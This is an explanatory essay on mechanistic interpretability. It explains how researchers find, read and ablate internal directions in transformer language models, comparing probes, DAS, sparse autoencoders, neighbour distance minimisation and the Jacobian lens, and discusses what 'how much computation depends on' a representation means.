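# Measuring how much of a language model's computation depends on a small set of internal representations

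## What it means for a model's computation to depend on a few directions

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to each piece of text that could come next. In doing so, it produces an enormous number of intermediate values, most of which have no obvious meaning to a person. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these values represent and what the model does with them. One question is whether a small set of internal representations steers most of a model's reasoning on some kinds of problem, while most of the internal activity does other work, such as keeping track of grammar. If so, a person who wants to know why a model gave some answer would have far less to inspect. Testing this idea requires defining both "representation" and "most".

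### Inside a transformer

Most language models today are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in the way interpretability researchers commonly do. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small neural network that works on each position's vector separately. Each part computes its output from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for every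 token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so information stays there until a later component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues therefore likened the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth, and they are scarce. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one, and just as many neurons have yet to read from it.

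A single number in this vector need not mean anything, because one could rotate the whole coordinate system and the model's weights together and get the same behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a unit vector v in the residual stream that may stand for a concept, and the dot product of v with an activation (the value of the stream on a particular input) gives the amount of that concept present. A subspace is the set of all combinations of several directions, and it can have very few dimensions. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes language models that pass features from early to late layers through low-dimensional subspaces, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2.

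Researchers study what a representation does by interfering with it. Ablation removes the representation during a forward pass or replaces it with an uninformative value, such as its average over many texts. Patching replaces part of an activation with the value it would have had on another input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving some of its activations, and inserting them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the inserted activations carried information about the landmark. Patching preserves what the two prompts share, such as the language and the form of the sentence. Ablation is less selective, because an activation usually carries several kinds of information and ablation can destroy them all.

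### Why a model might have a working memory

An intermediate is a value that a model computes on the way to an answer without outputting it. For example, a model's answer to "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" depends on the intermediate "spider", which the question doesn't mention. A representation resembles working memory when it holds an intermediate that one component writes once and several later components can read. Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a reason to expect something like this in language models, which is that a result stored in a common format can serve many processes.

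Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for the same expectation from first principles in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. Current models can solve some multi-step problems in a single forward pass. To evaluate (3 + 4) * 2, a model would naturally compute 7 first, which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Layers communicate only through the residual stream, so the stream has to carry the 7 from the layer that produces it to the layer that doubles it. Nanda combines this with the linear representation hypothesis, the view that models store concepts as directions, and concludes that some direction in the stream should correspond to the 7.

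So far, intermediates have a role in the computation, but not one that many components share. Nanda uses factual recall to explain why they might be shared. A model completes the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". At the token "Jordan", the model combines the current token with the previous one, "Michael", and the MLP layers use the combination as a key for retrieving facts. They retrieve "basketball", but also "Chicago" and much else, because the words "plays the sport of" come later and nothing yet indicates that the sport is needed. The model picks out the fact it needs only at the end of the sentence. It could also use "basketball" for other purposes, such as raising the probability of a basketball arena in a news story, and the names of many other players lead to the same concept. Since many components write and read the concept, it is efficient to represent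 it with one consistent direction, much as programmers give the parts of a large program a common interface.

The architecture requires an intermediate to pass through the residual stream, but the idea that it does so as a direction is an empirical hypothesis. The idea that many components share the direction is a guess about what training tends to find efficient. Nanda allows for exceptions. If only one circuit writes a concept and only one other circuit reads it, the pair may use a private direction, which a search for shared directions would miss.

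There is good experimental evidence that a model can take several reasoning steps in one pass. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt gave models questions that chain separate facts and required them to answer immediately, without written reasoning. For example, a model had to name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (86, so the answer is radon). Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions right and 34% of the three-step ones. Earlier studies had found that models rarely succeeded except through memorised answers and shortcuts.

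It is less clear whether the steps happen in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tried to decode the intermediate entities of multi-step questions from the activations at each layer. These entities could be decoded, but the final answer, which is supposed to depend on them, often became decodable at the same layer or earlier. On four-step questions given to Llama 3, the answer could be decoded at the last token at an earlier layer than the first intermediate entity could at the token naming the subject. Decoding shows where information is available, but a model may use a value before an outside decoder can detect it, so the result does not refute the idea that models store intermediates. It is evidence against the idea that the model works out each fact only after the previous one, and it suggests that the model reaches some answers by more than one route.

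The comparison with human working memory is also imperfect. A person who stops rehearsing a telephone number soon loses it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that a transformer can use attention to retrieve any representation from an earlier position in the text, provided an earlier layer computed it, so it doesn't need to carry a concept such as "spider" from token to token. So if ablating a concept at the last token changes nothing, the reason may be that an intact copy remains at an earlier token.

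### Three meanings of "how much"

Suppose a researcher finds a few directions that seem to hold intermediate results. Saying that much of the model's computation depends on them could mean that they account for a large share of the activation variance, that changing them has a large effect on the outputs, or that they matter for many kinds of tasks. A representation can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

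A toy case separates variance from effect. Let an activation have only two coordinates, x and y, which vary independently from one input to the next. The variance of x is 96 and the variance of y is 4, so y has 4% of the total. Let the output be 0.1x + 3y. For independent quantities the variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

- x contributes 0.1² × 96 = 0.96
- y contributes 3² × 4 = 36

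The output variance is 36.96, and y accounts for about 97% of it. Fixing y at its average means the output barely changes from one input to the next, while fixing x instead removes less than 3% of the variance.

The variance share can change while the computation stays the same. Suppose the model stores y at ten times its former size and gives it a weight of 0.3 instead of 3. The outputs are unchanged, but the variance of the stored coordinate rises to 400 and its share rises from 4% to about 81%. If x and y were correlated instead of independent, the output variance would also include the term 2 × 0.1 × 3 × cov(x, y), which can't be attributed to either coordinate alone.

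Trained networks show the same gap between variance and use. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify two features of its input, an easy linear one and a hard, highly nonlinear one. It classified both perfectly on new data. In the layer just before the output, where the two features played the same role, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for about 5%. Part of this gap came from the order of learning. Networks tend to learn easy features first and represent them more strongly, and training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The rest arose because a nonlinear feature can take several forms that are not linearly equivalent, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. An analyst who kept only the highest-variance directions would have seen the easy feature and largely missed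 the hard one.

Many low-variance directions may do nothing, so low variance is not a sign of importance. The J-space, the set of word-related activations at the centre of the Anthropic paper, never accounts for more than 10% of activation variance. This doesn't show whether the J-space is important, which has to be tested by intervening on it.

The range of tasks a representation affects is a separate matter. In the Michael Jordan example, removing "Chicago" at the token "Jordan" should seriously damage the model's answer to a question about the city but leave its answer to a question about the sport unchanged. Averaged over a large body of ordinary text, the effect of that removal would be close to zero, because predicting ordinary text rarely requires the fact. A representation that is decisive for a few kinds of question may therefore look negligible in a general test. A large effect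 on one task also doesn't indicate how large the effect will be on another.

### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

Even for a single task and a single measure of effect, depending on a representation can mean that the representation is necessary or that it is sufficient. It is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if restoring it alone brings back the behaviour in a run where the behaviour would otherwise fail. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, inserting an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests necessity, and inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests sufficiency. They show that neither property implies the other, using a circuit in which a component C drives the output and depends on two earlier components, A and B.

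If C needs both inputs (C = A AND B), removing either one destroys the behaviour, so each is necessary. Restoring only one while the other is still corrupted recovers nothing, so neither is sufficient. If C needs only one input (C = A OR B), restoring either one recovers the behaviour, so each is sufficient. Removing one changes nothing as long as the other remains, so neither is necessary. Suppose an experimenter reports, for each component, the percentage of the behaviour lost when it is removed or recovered when it is restored. For comparison, the last row of the table shows a circuit that adds two equal contributions.

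| Circuit | Lost without A | Lost without B | Sum of losses | Recovered with A alone | Recovered with B alone | Sum of recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 100% | 100% | 200% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A OR B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 200% |
| A + B, equal parts | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The figures can be treated as shares of a whole only in the additive circuit. In the OR circuit, an experimenter who removes one component at a time would conclude that neither A nor B does anything, even though removing both stops the behaviour. Self-repair adds a further complication in real models, because a backup component becomes active only after the experimenter disables the original.

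Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found these patterns in a real model. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, they studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They sorted the connections between components into AND, OR and additive groups according to which direction of patching detected them, then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the output probabilities changed. For AND groups, removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one. For OR groups, removing one had little effect. For additive groups, removing two had a clearly larger effect than removing one. Because they also used patching to sort the connections, this partly checks the method against itself, but comparing one removal with two adds new information. The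 additive groups also contributed the most to the output, which suggests that adding up separate effects, though unreliable in general, will not always give badly wrong results.

In another experiment on GPT-2 small, a set of features passed a test of necessity but failed a test of sufficiency. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* uses sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, to trace a chain of features concerned with being inside brackets. In a sentence where the model gave a closing bracket a probability of 42.2%, ablating the chain removed almost all of that probability, while ablating a control chain of the same size lowered it by 3 percentage points. But ablating everything except the features under study turned the output into nonsense. The other features may also have been necessary, or the remaining activations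 may have been so unlike those in training that no set of features could have passed the test.

Epidemiologists face this arithmetic problem with the attributable fraction, the share of disease risk that would disappear if people exposed to some risk factor had only the risk of the unexposed. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, notes that the fractions for different factors, taken one at a time, usually sum to more than 100%, because a heart attack that required both high blood pressure and high cholesterol counts in full towards each. Following the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, Levine calls it meaningless to divide causation among interacting factors. Levine adds that a fraction means little until someone specifies the intervention, since reducing obesity through diet and exercise would not change mortality in the same way as reducing it through liposuction.

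Setting a direction in a language model to zero, setting it to its average and patching in its value from another prompt can give three different measurements of how much the model depends on that direction. No single percentage is therefore "the share of computation" that a few directions perform. An experimenter can report a narrower result, such as how many fewer two-step questions a model answers correctly after certain directions in certain layers are ablated.

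## Choosing which representations to test

An experimenter first has to choose which directions to ablate. A residual stream contains infinitely many, so researchers search for directions with some useful property. The search methods differ mainly in the property researchers look for.

| Method | What it optimises | What the researcher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Variance along each direction | Activations |
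| Linear probe or difference of means | How well a person can read a labelled quantity from the activation | Activations with labels |
| Sparse autoencoder | Accurate reconstruction from few features | A very large set of activations |
| Distributed alignment search | Effect on the output | A hypothesis, and prompts that test it |
| Neighbour distance minimisation | Independence between subspaces | Activations |
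| Jacobian lens | Nothing: it averages the model's own gradients | A sample of text |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. In the earlier toy case, where the output was 0.1x + 3y, PCA would pick x first, even though x accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the output.

A linear probe predicts some labelled quantity, such as a date, from the dot product of an activation with a trained vector. A difference of means is even simpler. To get a direction for "spider", a researcher averages the activations on prompts that imply a spider and subtracts the average activation on prompts about animals in general. Both methods find directions from which a person can read a value, but neither uses the model's output to find them.

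A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a dictionary that can hold a million features. It is trained to reconstruct each activation accurately using only a few of those features. The researcher doesn't need labels to train it, but has to work out afterwards what each feature means.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the model's output to choose a subspace. Usually, a researcher starts with a hypothesis, for instance that the model stores the animal at a certain layer, and collects pairs of prompts about different animals. An optimiser then looks for a subspace whose contents, when copied from one prompt to the other, change the answer as the hypothesis predicts. DAS can only find variables that somebody has thought of. Because it selects for influence on the output, it may also find a subspace that can change the answer but that the model doesn't normally use.

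### Readable directions that the model does not use

A probe's success doesn't show that a model uses the directions the probe finds. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, tested this with questions such as how many days there are between March 15th and June 22nd. They trained a probe on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and it recovered each date's position in the year with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. But ablating the probe's directions lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, about as much as ablating random directions. Ablating a four-dimensional subspace found with DAS at the same layer lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%.

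The two methods can disagree because they depend on different quantities. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations and c the covariance between the activations and the label. The best linear probe points along Σ⁻¹c, which depends on the data and the label but not on what later layers do. The direction whose removal most affects an output f is, to a first approximation, the top eigenvector of G = E[∇f ∇fᵀ], where the gradient ∇f measures how sensitive the output is to each coordinate. In the toy case, a probe for x would be perfectly accurate and would point along x, even though x has almost no effect on the output.

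Fadnavis and colleagues also measured the angle between the two subspaces. It was 88°, close to the average of 88.3° for random subspaces of the same size. The angle is weaker evidence than the ablation, because almost any two small subspaces are nearly perpendicular in a stream of 2,304 dimensions. A comparison of nine methods is more informative. Removing the subspaces found by the probe and by two methods designed to erase whatever a probe can detect did not lower accuracy. Removing those found by PCA, gradients and a fast approximation to patching lowered it by 5 to 18.5 points, and removing the one found by DAS lowered it by 36 to 42. On this task, choosing directions by their variance worked better than choosing them by how well a probe could read them.

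A probe can be highly accurate on an untrained model. In Pythia 1.4B, an open model with published training checkpoints, a probe for dates reached an R² of 0.956 before the first training step. A network with random weights still preserves a lot of information about its input that a probe can use.

It is less clear what the DAS subspace represents. The main ablation was at layer 1 of 26, and the SAE features closest to the subspace there respond to forms of the verb "to be". The researchers also used an unusual version of DAS, which looks for a subspace to remove instead of one to exchange. (They describe training as minimising the loss under ablation, which would select harmless directions, so the sign is presumably a mistake.) A search for the most damaging ablation can find a direction that isn't a variable. In the toy case, ablating y changes the output by an amount with variance 36,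 but ablating the diagonal direction halfway between x and y gives a variance of 240, because it mixes some of the large variation in x into y. But the loss on date questions was 12.6 times the average loss on 240 unrelated prompts, so the subspace does matter particularly for dates. The negative result about the probe doesn't depend on DAS.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a similar gap in arithmetic. They trained small transformers to give one digit of a number N written in base B, where D is the position of the digit. The textbook method is to divide N by B^D, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. A probe could recover the quotient N/B^D at the token for D with an R² of 0.96, but an experiment showed that the answer positions were getting only the digit position from that token. The researchers replaced what the answer positions receive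 from the token with what they would have received in another problem. Using a problem with a different N or B never changed the answer, as it should have if the token were passing on the quotient. Using a problem with a different D produced the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. Darade and Thorat don't rule out that the network computes a quotient later, at the answer positions.

### Dividing the whole stream without labels

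Probes and DAS both need a person to specify what to look for. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) proposes neighbour distance minimisation, which doesn't. The method builds on the observation that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, the subject of a sentence may be Alice or Bob but not both, so a model can represent all the possible subjects in one small subspace with little interference. A sentence's subject and topic occur together, so training should favour keeping them in perpendicular subspaces, where they interfere less.

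The method tries to recover this arrangement by rotating the stream's coordinates and cutting them into blocks. For example, a three-dimensional stream might have one group of features that point along three lines in the horizontal plane and another group that point up or down. Each activation is the sum of one feature from each group. The activations fall on the three lines when projected onto the horizontal plane, so each has a close neighbour, but they spread over an area when projected onto a vertical plane, where their neighbours are further away. The method therefore looks for the rotation that minimises the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each block. It starts with small blocks of equal size and merges any two that still share a lot of information.

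To test the result, Huang and Hahn used tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 small computes the answer. They changed one variable at a time, such as the previous token or the name of the subject, and patched each subspace separately. If the method works, nearly all of the effect should come from one subspace. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if the effect is spread evenly across the subspaces and approaches 1 if one subspace has all of it. The average was 0.71 for their method, 0.56 for clusters of SAE features, 0.38 and 0.32 for two arrangements of principal components, and 0.21 for random subspaces. These averages make the method look somewhat better than it is. Huang and Hahn chose its settings using the same tests, and without adjustments for the subspaces' size or variance, the SAE clusters did better on two of the five tests.

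The subspaces can separate mechanisms as well as variables. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba, a text falsely stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and had it complete a sentence about Planck's prize. Patching one subspace of 256 dimensions affected only the model's recall of the true answer, and patching another of 64 dimensions affected only its copying of the false one. But the smallest blocks had 32 dimensions, too coarse to isolate a variable with only a few possible values, and some of the small subspaces had no clear interpretation.

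### Deriving the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. This method gives every vocabulary token a direction at every layer, based on how activations affect the model's current and later outputs.

The derivation starts with a small change δ to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at position t and at every later position t′. If δ is small, the effect is approximately linear:

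change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final stream per unit change in coordinate j at layer ℓ.

This matrix is different for every prompt and every pair of positions. The second step is to average it over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 sequences of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

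J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The third step is to multiply J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix W_U, which converts the final stream into a score for each token. The product W_U J_ℓ has one row per token. The row for "spider" is the J-lens vector for "spider" at layer ℓ, and a small push along it raises the average score of "spider" more than a push of the same size in any other direction. To read an activation, a researcher computes

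lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before the unembedding and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are the words that the activation would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to say.

The averaging matters because a concept has different effects in different contexts. In a question about legs, a representation of "spider" raises the score of "eight", and in a sentence about silk it might raise "web". Suppose that in each of ten contexts it raises "spider" by 1 point and some other word, different each time, by 3 points. In each context, the other word gets the larger increase. Averaged over all ten, "spider" rises by 1 point and each of the other words by 0.3. The average therefore picks out the word that the representation makes the model more likely to produce across contexts, and suppresses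 words that reflect how the model is using the representation in one context. Consistent with this reasoning, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) decoded the strongest directions of Jacobians for single inputs and found many concepts related to the most likely next token.

As *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out, a Jacobian is accurate only near the activation where it is computed, and an average of Jacobians may not behave like any one of them. For example, if a concept raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero. One remedy is to average only over similar activations. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a version that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and computes a separate average for each.

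The J-lens is not very sensitive to the details of how it is computed. With ten text sequences instead of 1,000, it still found intermediates better than the two older lenses described below. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers stopped the calculation at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. A researcher has to compute the matrices separately for each model, but each reading then takes only one matrix multiplication per layer.

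### Why the J-space is not a subspace

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions. These vectors generally span the whole stream, so any activation can be written as a linear combination of them. If the J-space were defined as the set of all such combinations, it would be the same as the stream.

A few J-lens vectors are enough to approximate some activations but not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore defines the J-space as the set of all weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors, with nonnegative weights and k usually no more than 25. For a fixed choice of k vectors, these sums form a cone, a region that starts at the origin and widens outwards. The J-space is the union of the cones for every possible choice.

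A small example shows why the J-space isn't a linear subspace. Suppose the residual stream is a plane with three J-lens vectors, pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and k is 1, so each point in the J-space is a nonnegative multiple of a single vector. The J-space is then three rays from the origin. A linear subspace contains the sum of any two of its points, but adding points at equal distances along the first two rays gives a point at 60°, which is on none of the rays. A linear subspace also contains the negative of each of its points, but the negative of a point at 0° is at 180°, which is not on any of the rays either. If negative weights and any number of vectors were allowed, combinations of the three vectors would fill the plane.

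An experimenter can remove everything in a subspace with one fixed projection, but for the J-space they first have to find which vectors are active at each position and layer. There are too many possible sets of 25 vectors to check them all, so the researchers used an approximate search called gradient pursuit. It finds the J-lens vector that best matches the activation, adds it to the set, adjusts the weights on the chosen vectors to reduce the error, and then looks for the vector that best matches the remainder. Taking the 25 vectors with the largest dot products would give many near-duplicates, such as "spider" and "spiders". Gradient pursuit is less likely to choose both, because once "spider" is in the set, the remainder no longer contains what the two vectors have in common. The final weighted sum is the activation's J-space component, and the rest is its non-J-space component.

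### Where the J-space is active and how much it holds

Anthropic's researchers number layers by percentage of depth. In Sonnet 4.5, they find the J-space's useful content between about layers 38 and 92. Before layer 38, the readings are mostly noise. From there on, each reading concentrates on a few tokens, and the same concepts tend to stay at the top from one position to the next. In the last few layers, the readings switch to the token the model is about to output.

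These signs all come from the J-lens itself, so the early layers might hold content that the lens fails to detect. The researchers therefore ran a test that doesn't use the lens. In forty sentences, they replaced the input for a country's name with a mixture of two countries, such as 60% one and 40% the other, using sixteen pairs in all. At each layer they measured how far the activation lay along the line between the two pure cases. In early layers it moved smoothly as the proportions changed. From about layer 38 it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. So the model's processing does change at that depth, but earlier layers might still contain content that the model could put into words. The upper boundary is less secure, because *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the choice as "somewhat post-hoc" and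 gives no principled way to tell an intermediate from a word that the model is preparing to say.

The researchers measured the J-space's capacity in two ways. In the first, they added J-lens vectors to the reconstruction of an activation one at a time, until the next vector helped less than a vector from a random set would. In layers 38 to 92, the median stopping point was about 25 vectors. At that point, the vectors explained at most 10% more of the activation variance than random directions did. This comparison is fairer than the raw figure because any 25 directions chosen to fit an activation will explain some of its variance.

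In the second measurement, which concerned concepts, the model read lists of 80 words, and after each word the researchers checked which list words were among the top 25 in the J-lens. With unrelated words, about six of those read so far were present somewhere between layers 38 and 92, but only one or two at a single layer. The count of six didn't grow as the list went on. With words from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including animals the model hadn't read yet. The model was evidently representing the category, which shows up in the lens as many animal names at once. Twenty-five active vectors may therefore represent only a few concepts.

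SAE features also show how selective the J-space is. A feature counts as aligned with the J-space if its direction closely matches a few J-lens vectors instead of weakly matching many. At most about 15% of the features at any layer were aligned, not counting those that mainly trigger the next token. The least aligned features mostly track syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

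### Comparison with the logit and tuned lenses

Two older methods also turn activations into ranked lists of tokens. The logit lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate activation, as if J_ℓ were the identity matrix. This assumes directions mean the same thing at every layer, which is roughly true near the end of the model but less so earlier. The tuned lens trains a correction for each layer to make the list match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

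The tuned lens is not useful for finding intermediate steps because it learns to predict the model's answer from early clues. In one of Anthropic's test prompts, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out a planet, Mars, to name its colour, red. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" but gave meaningless fragments before layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards.

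The researchers used six sets of prompts with known single-token intermediates to measure how highly each lens ranked the intermediate. The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and word associations, and large on the other four sets, which included arithmetic, rhyme planning and questions in several languages. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost none of the intermediates on associations and rhymes. However, the tuned lens was best at predicting the next token throughout the network, while the J-lens was worst through most of it.

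A good reading could still come from a direction that the model doesn't use, so *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports an ablation test. The researchers removed each lens's direction for the intermediate and measured how far the output probabilities moved (the KL divergence). On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction moved them about twice as far as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Some advantage is to be expected, since the J-lens is built from effects on outputs. The result wasn't guaranteed, though, because those effects are averaged over ordinary text, while the test used particular questions whose intermediates never appear in the output.

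### Concepts longer than one token

All three lenses are limited to concepts whose names are single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the J-lens can show only "black", and "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". A reader may guess the rest of the word, but ablating "black" does not ablate the concept of blackmail. Some abstract concepts may have no short name.

The researchers tried two extensions. The first, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that end just before the word would naturally come, without using it earlier. They average the activations at the end of these passages, subtract the average for all the other words, and multiply by the inverse covariance matrix. On 126 multi-step questions whose intermediates were one to four tokens long, the J-lens became much less reliable as the intermediates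 got longer, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length. The template lens can also be used to change the model's answers. When the model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed its answer from Russian to German.

This success is instructive, because a template is a kind of probe. Its formula, the inverse covariance multiplied by a difference of means, has the same form as Σ⁻¹c, the probe direction that proved useless in the study of dates. The difference is in the label. The date probe predicted a fact about the input, whereas a template predicts what the model itself is about to say. For Gaussian activations, a result called Stein's lemma states that

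E[∇g(h)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(h)(h − μ)]

where μ is the mean activation. If g is the model's probability of saying a word, the left side is the average gradient, which is close to what the J-lens computes, and the right side is the template. Under this assumption, a direction chosen for readability and one chosen for average effect are the same. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a similar argument to connect the J-lens to the best linear readout. Real activations aren't Gaussian, so the two can still differ, and the template lens does sometimes share the tuned lens's habit of jumping to the answer. It is also expensive, since each word takes a few hundred forward passes.

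The second extension, the oracle lens, doesn't need a fixed list. Anthropic's researchers trained one model to convert any short phrase into a template vector, and another, the oracle, to propose phrases whose vectors add up to as much of a given activation as possible. In one example, a user reported a painkiller overdose and then asked a follow-up question. The oracle's phrases for an activation at that question included "this dosage be toxic" and "that's dangerous!" Phrases can show how concepts relate, which a list of separate words can't.

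In Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle's phrases explained an average of 31% of the whitened activation variance during the model's own turns. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, which stops a few large directions from dominating the total. This figure isn't comparable with the J-space's 10%, which is a share of ordinary variance. Still, the result suggests that the J-lens misses some content that the model could put into words.

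### What speaks for each method

DAS is the strongest choice when you have a definite hypothesis and pairs of prompts that differ in one variable, because it tests whether that variable controls the answer. It needs to be evaluated on new prompts and compared with random subspaces, since an optimiser will usually find a subspace that works on the training prompts.

Probes and differences of means take little compute and work for any concept that a researcher can label, even one with no name in the vocabulary, so they are a reasonable way to generate candidates for ablation. If ablating a candidate direction changes nothing, that is evidence that the model doesn't depend on that direction, but the model could still depend on the concept because it may be using another copy of the same information.

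SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, and they include the grammatical and structural features that the J-lens leaves out. But their features may divide a representation too finely to test one by one. When Fadnavis and colleagues individually ablated 15 features associated with their DAS subspace, 14 of the ablations had almost no effect, although ablating the whole subspace destroyed the model's performance. Neighbour distance minimisation instead groups alternative values of a variable into one subspace. It suits a researcher who wants to divide up the entire stream, but Huang and Hahn tested it only on models with up to about two billion parameters. PCA takes the least work and is a good baseline for the other methods.

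The J-lens is useful for testing whether a few representations steer multi-step reasoning because it picks a small set without any information about the task. An experimenter can apply the same vectors to arithmetic, translation and factual questions and compare the results. A weak effect would be hard to interpret, because the model might be reasoning with concepts that have no single-token name. Combining the J-lens with another method helps. Anthropic's researchers obtained directions for unspoken intermediates from differences of means, without using the J-lens, and then split each direction into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component typically explained only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance. The researchers could intervene on each part separately to see which one the model's answers depended on.

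## Removing the representations and measuring what is lost

An ablation experiment runs a model on the same input with and without certain directions and compares the outputs. The size of the effect depends on how many directions the experimenter removes, where and how they are removed, what replaces them, and what the damage is compared with.

### Subtracting directions that overlap

To remove a unit vector v from an activation h, an experimenter subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

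h′ = h − (v · h) v

Afterwards, v · h′ is zero and everything perpendicular to v is unchanged. To remove several perpendicular directions, one can apply the formula to each in turn. This method fails when the directions are far from perpendicular, as J-lens vectors often are. For example, the vectors for "spider" and "spiders" point in nearly the same direction.

Suppose we remove the directions v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), in that order, from the activation h = (0, 1). The activation has no component along v₁, so the first removal changes nothing. Its component along v₂ is 0.8, so the second removal subtracts 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64) and leaves (−0.48, 0.36). This result has no component along v₂, but it has a component of −0.48 along v₁, which the first removal was supposed to eliminate. Removing the directions in the opposite order leaves (0, 0.36), which still has a component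 along v₂.

Joint removal avoids this. If the directions are the columns of a matrix V, then

h′ = h − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀh

The inverse corrects for the overlap. In the example it gives weights of −0.75 and 1.25, and −0.75v₁ + 1.25v₂ = (0, 1), which is all of h. Nothing is left after the subtraction because v₁ and v₂ together span the plane. If two columns are identical, the inverse doesn't exist and a pseudoinverse replaces it. Calculating every projection from the original h and subtracting them all at once doesn't correct for overlap. With two copies of the same vector, this subtracts the content twice and leaves it in the activation with its sign reversed.

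Removing one word's direction, even correctly, also weakens any other word whose direction overlaps with it. For example, an activation that lies exactly along v₂ has an amount of 1 in that direction. Removing v₁ turns the activation into (0, 0.8), which reduces the amount along v₂ to 0.64.

### What to put in their place

The formula above sets the amount of v to zero. More generally, an experimenter can set it to any value a:

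h′ = h + (a − v · h) v

The usual choices for a are zero, the average amount over many texts, and the amount found on another input picked at random, which is called resampling. They can give very different results. In the earlier toy case, the output included the term 3y, and y had a variance of 4. Suppose that y also has an average of 10. The mean squared change in the output is then

- 3² × 4 = 36 if the average replaces y
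- 3² × (4 + 4) = 72 if a value from another input replaces y, because the variances of two independent draws add
- 3² × (4 + 10²) = 936 if zero replaces y

Replacing y with its average removes only the information y carries about the particular input. Setting y to zero also removes a constant that later layers may rely on for every input. However, the average may be a value that never occurs in the model. If a direction holds +1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural ones, its average is close to zero, which represents neither. Resampling always inserts a value that does occur, but it gives the model wrong information instead of none, and the experimenter has to average over many draws.

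The average amount of a concept like "spider", which is absent from most text, should be small, so setting the amount to zero is nearly the same as setting it to the average. This is a reason to use zero in experiments on the J-space, as Anthropic's researchers do. The average is a better choice for information that is always present, such as a token's position in the text.

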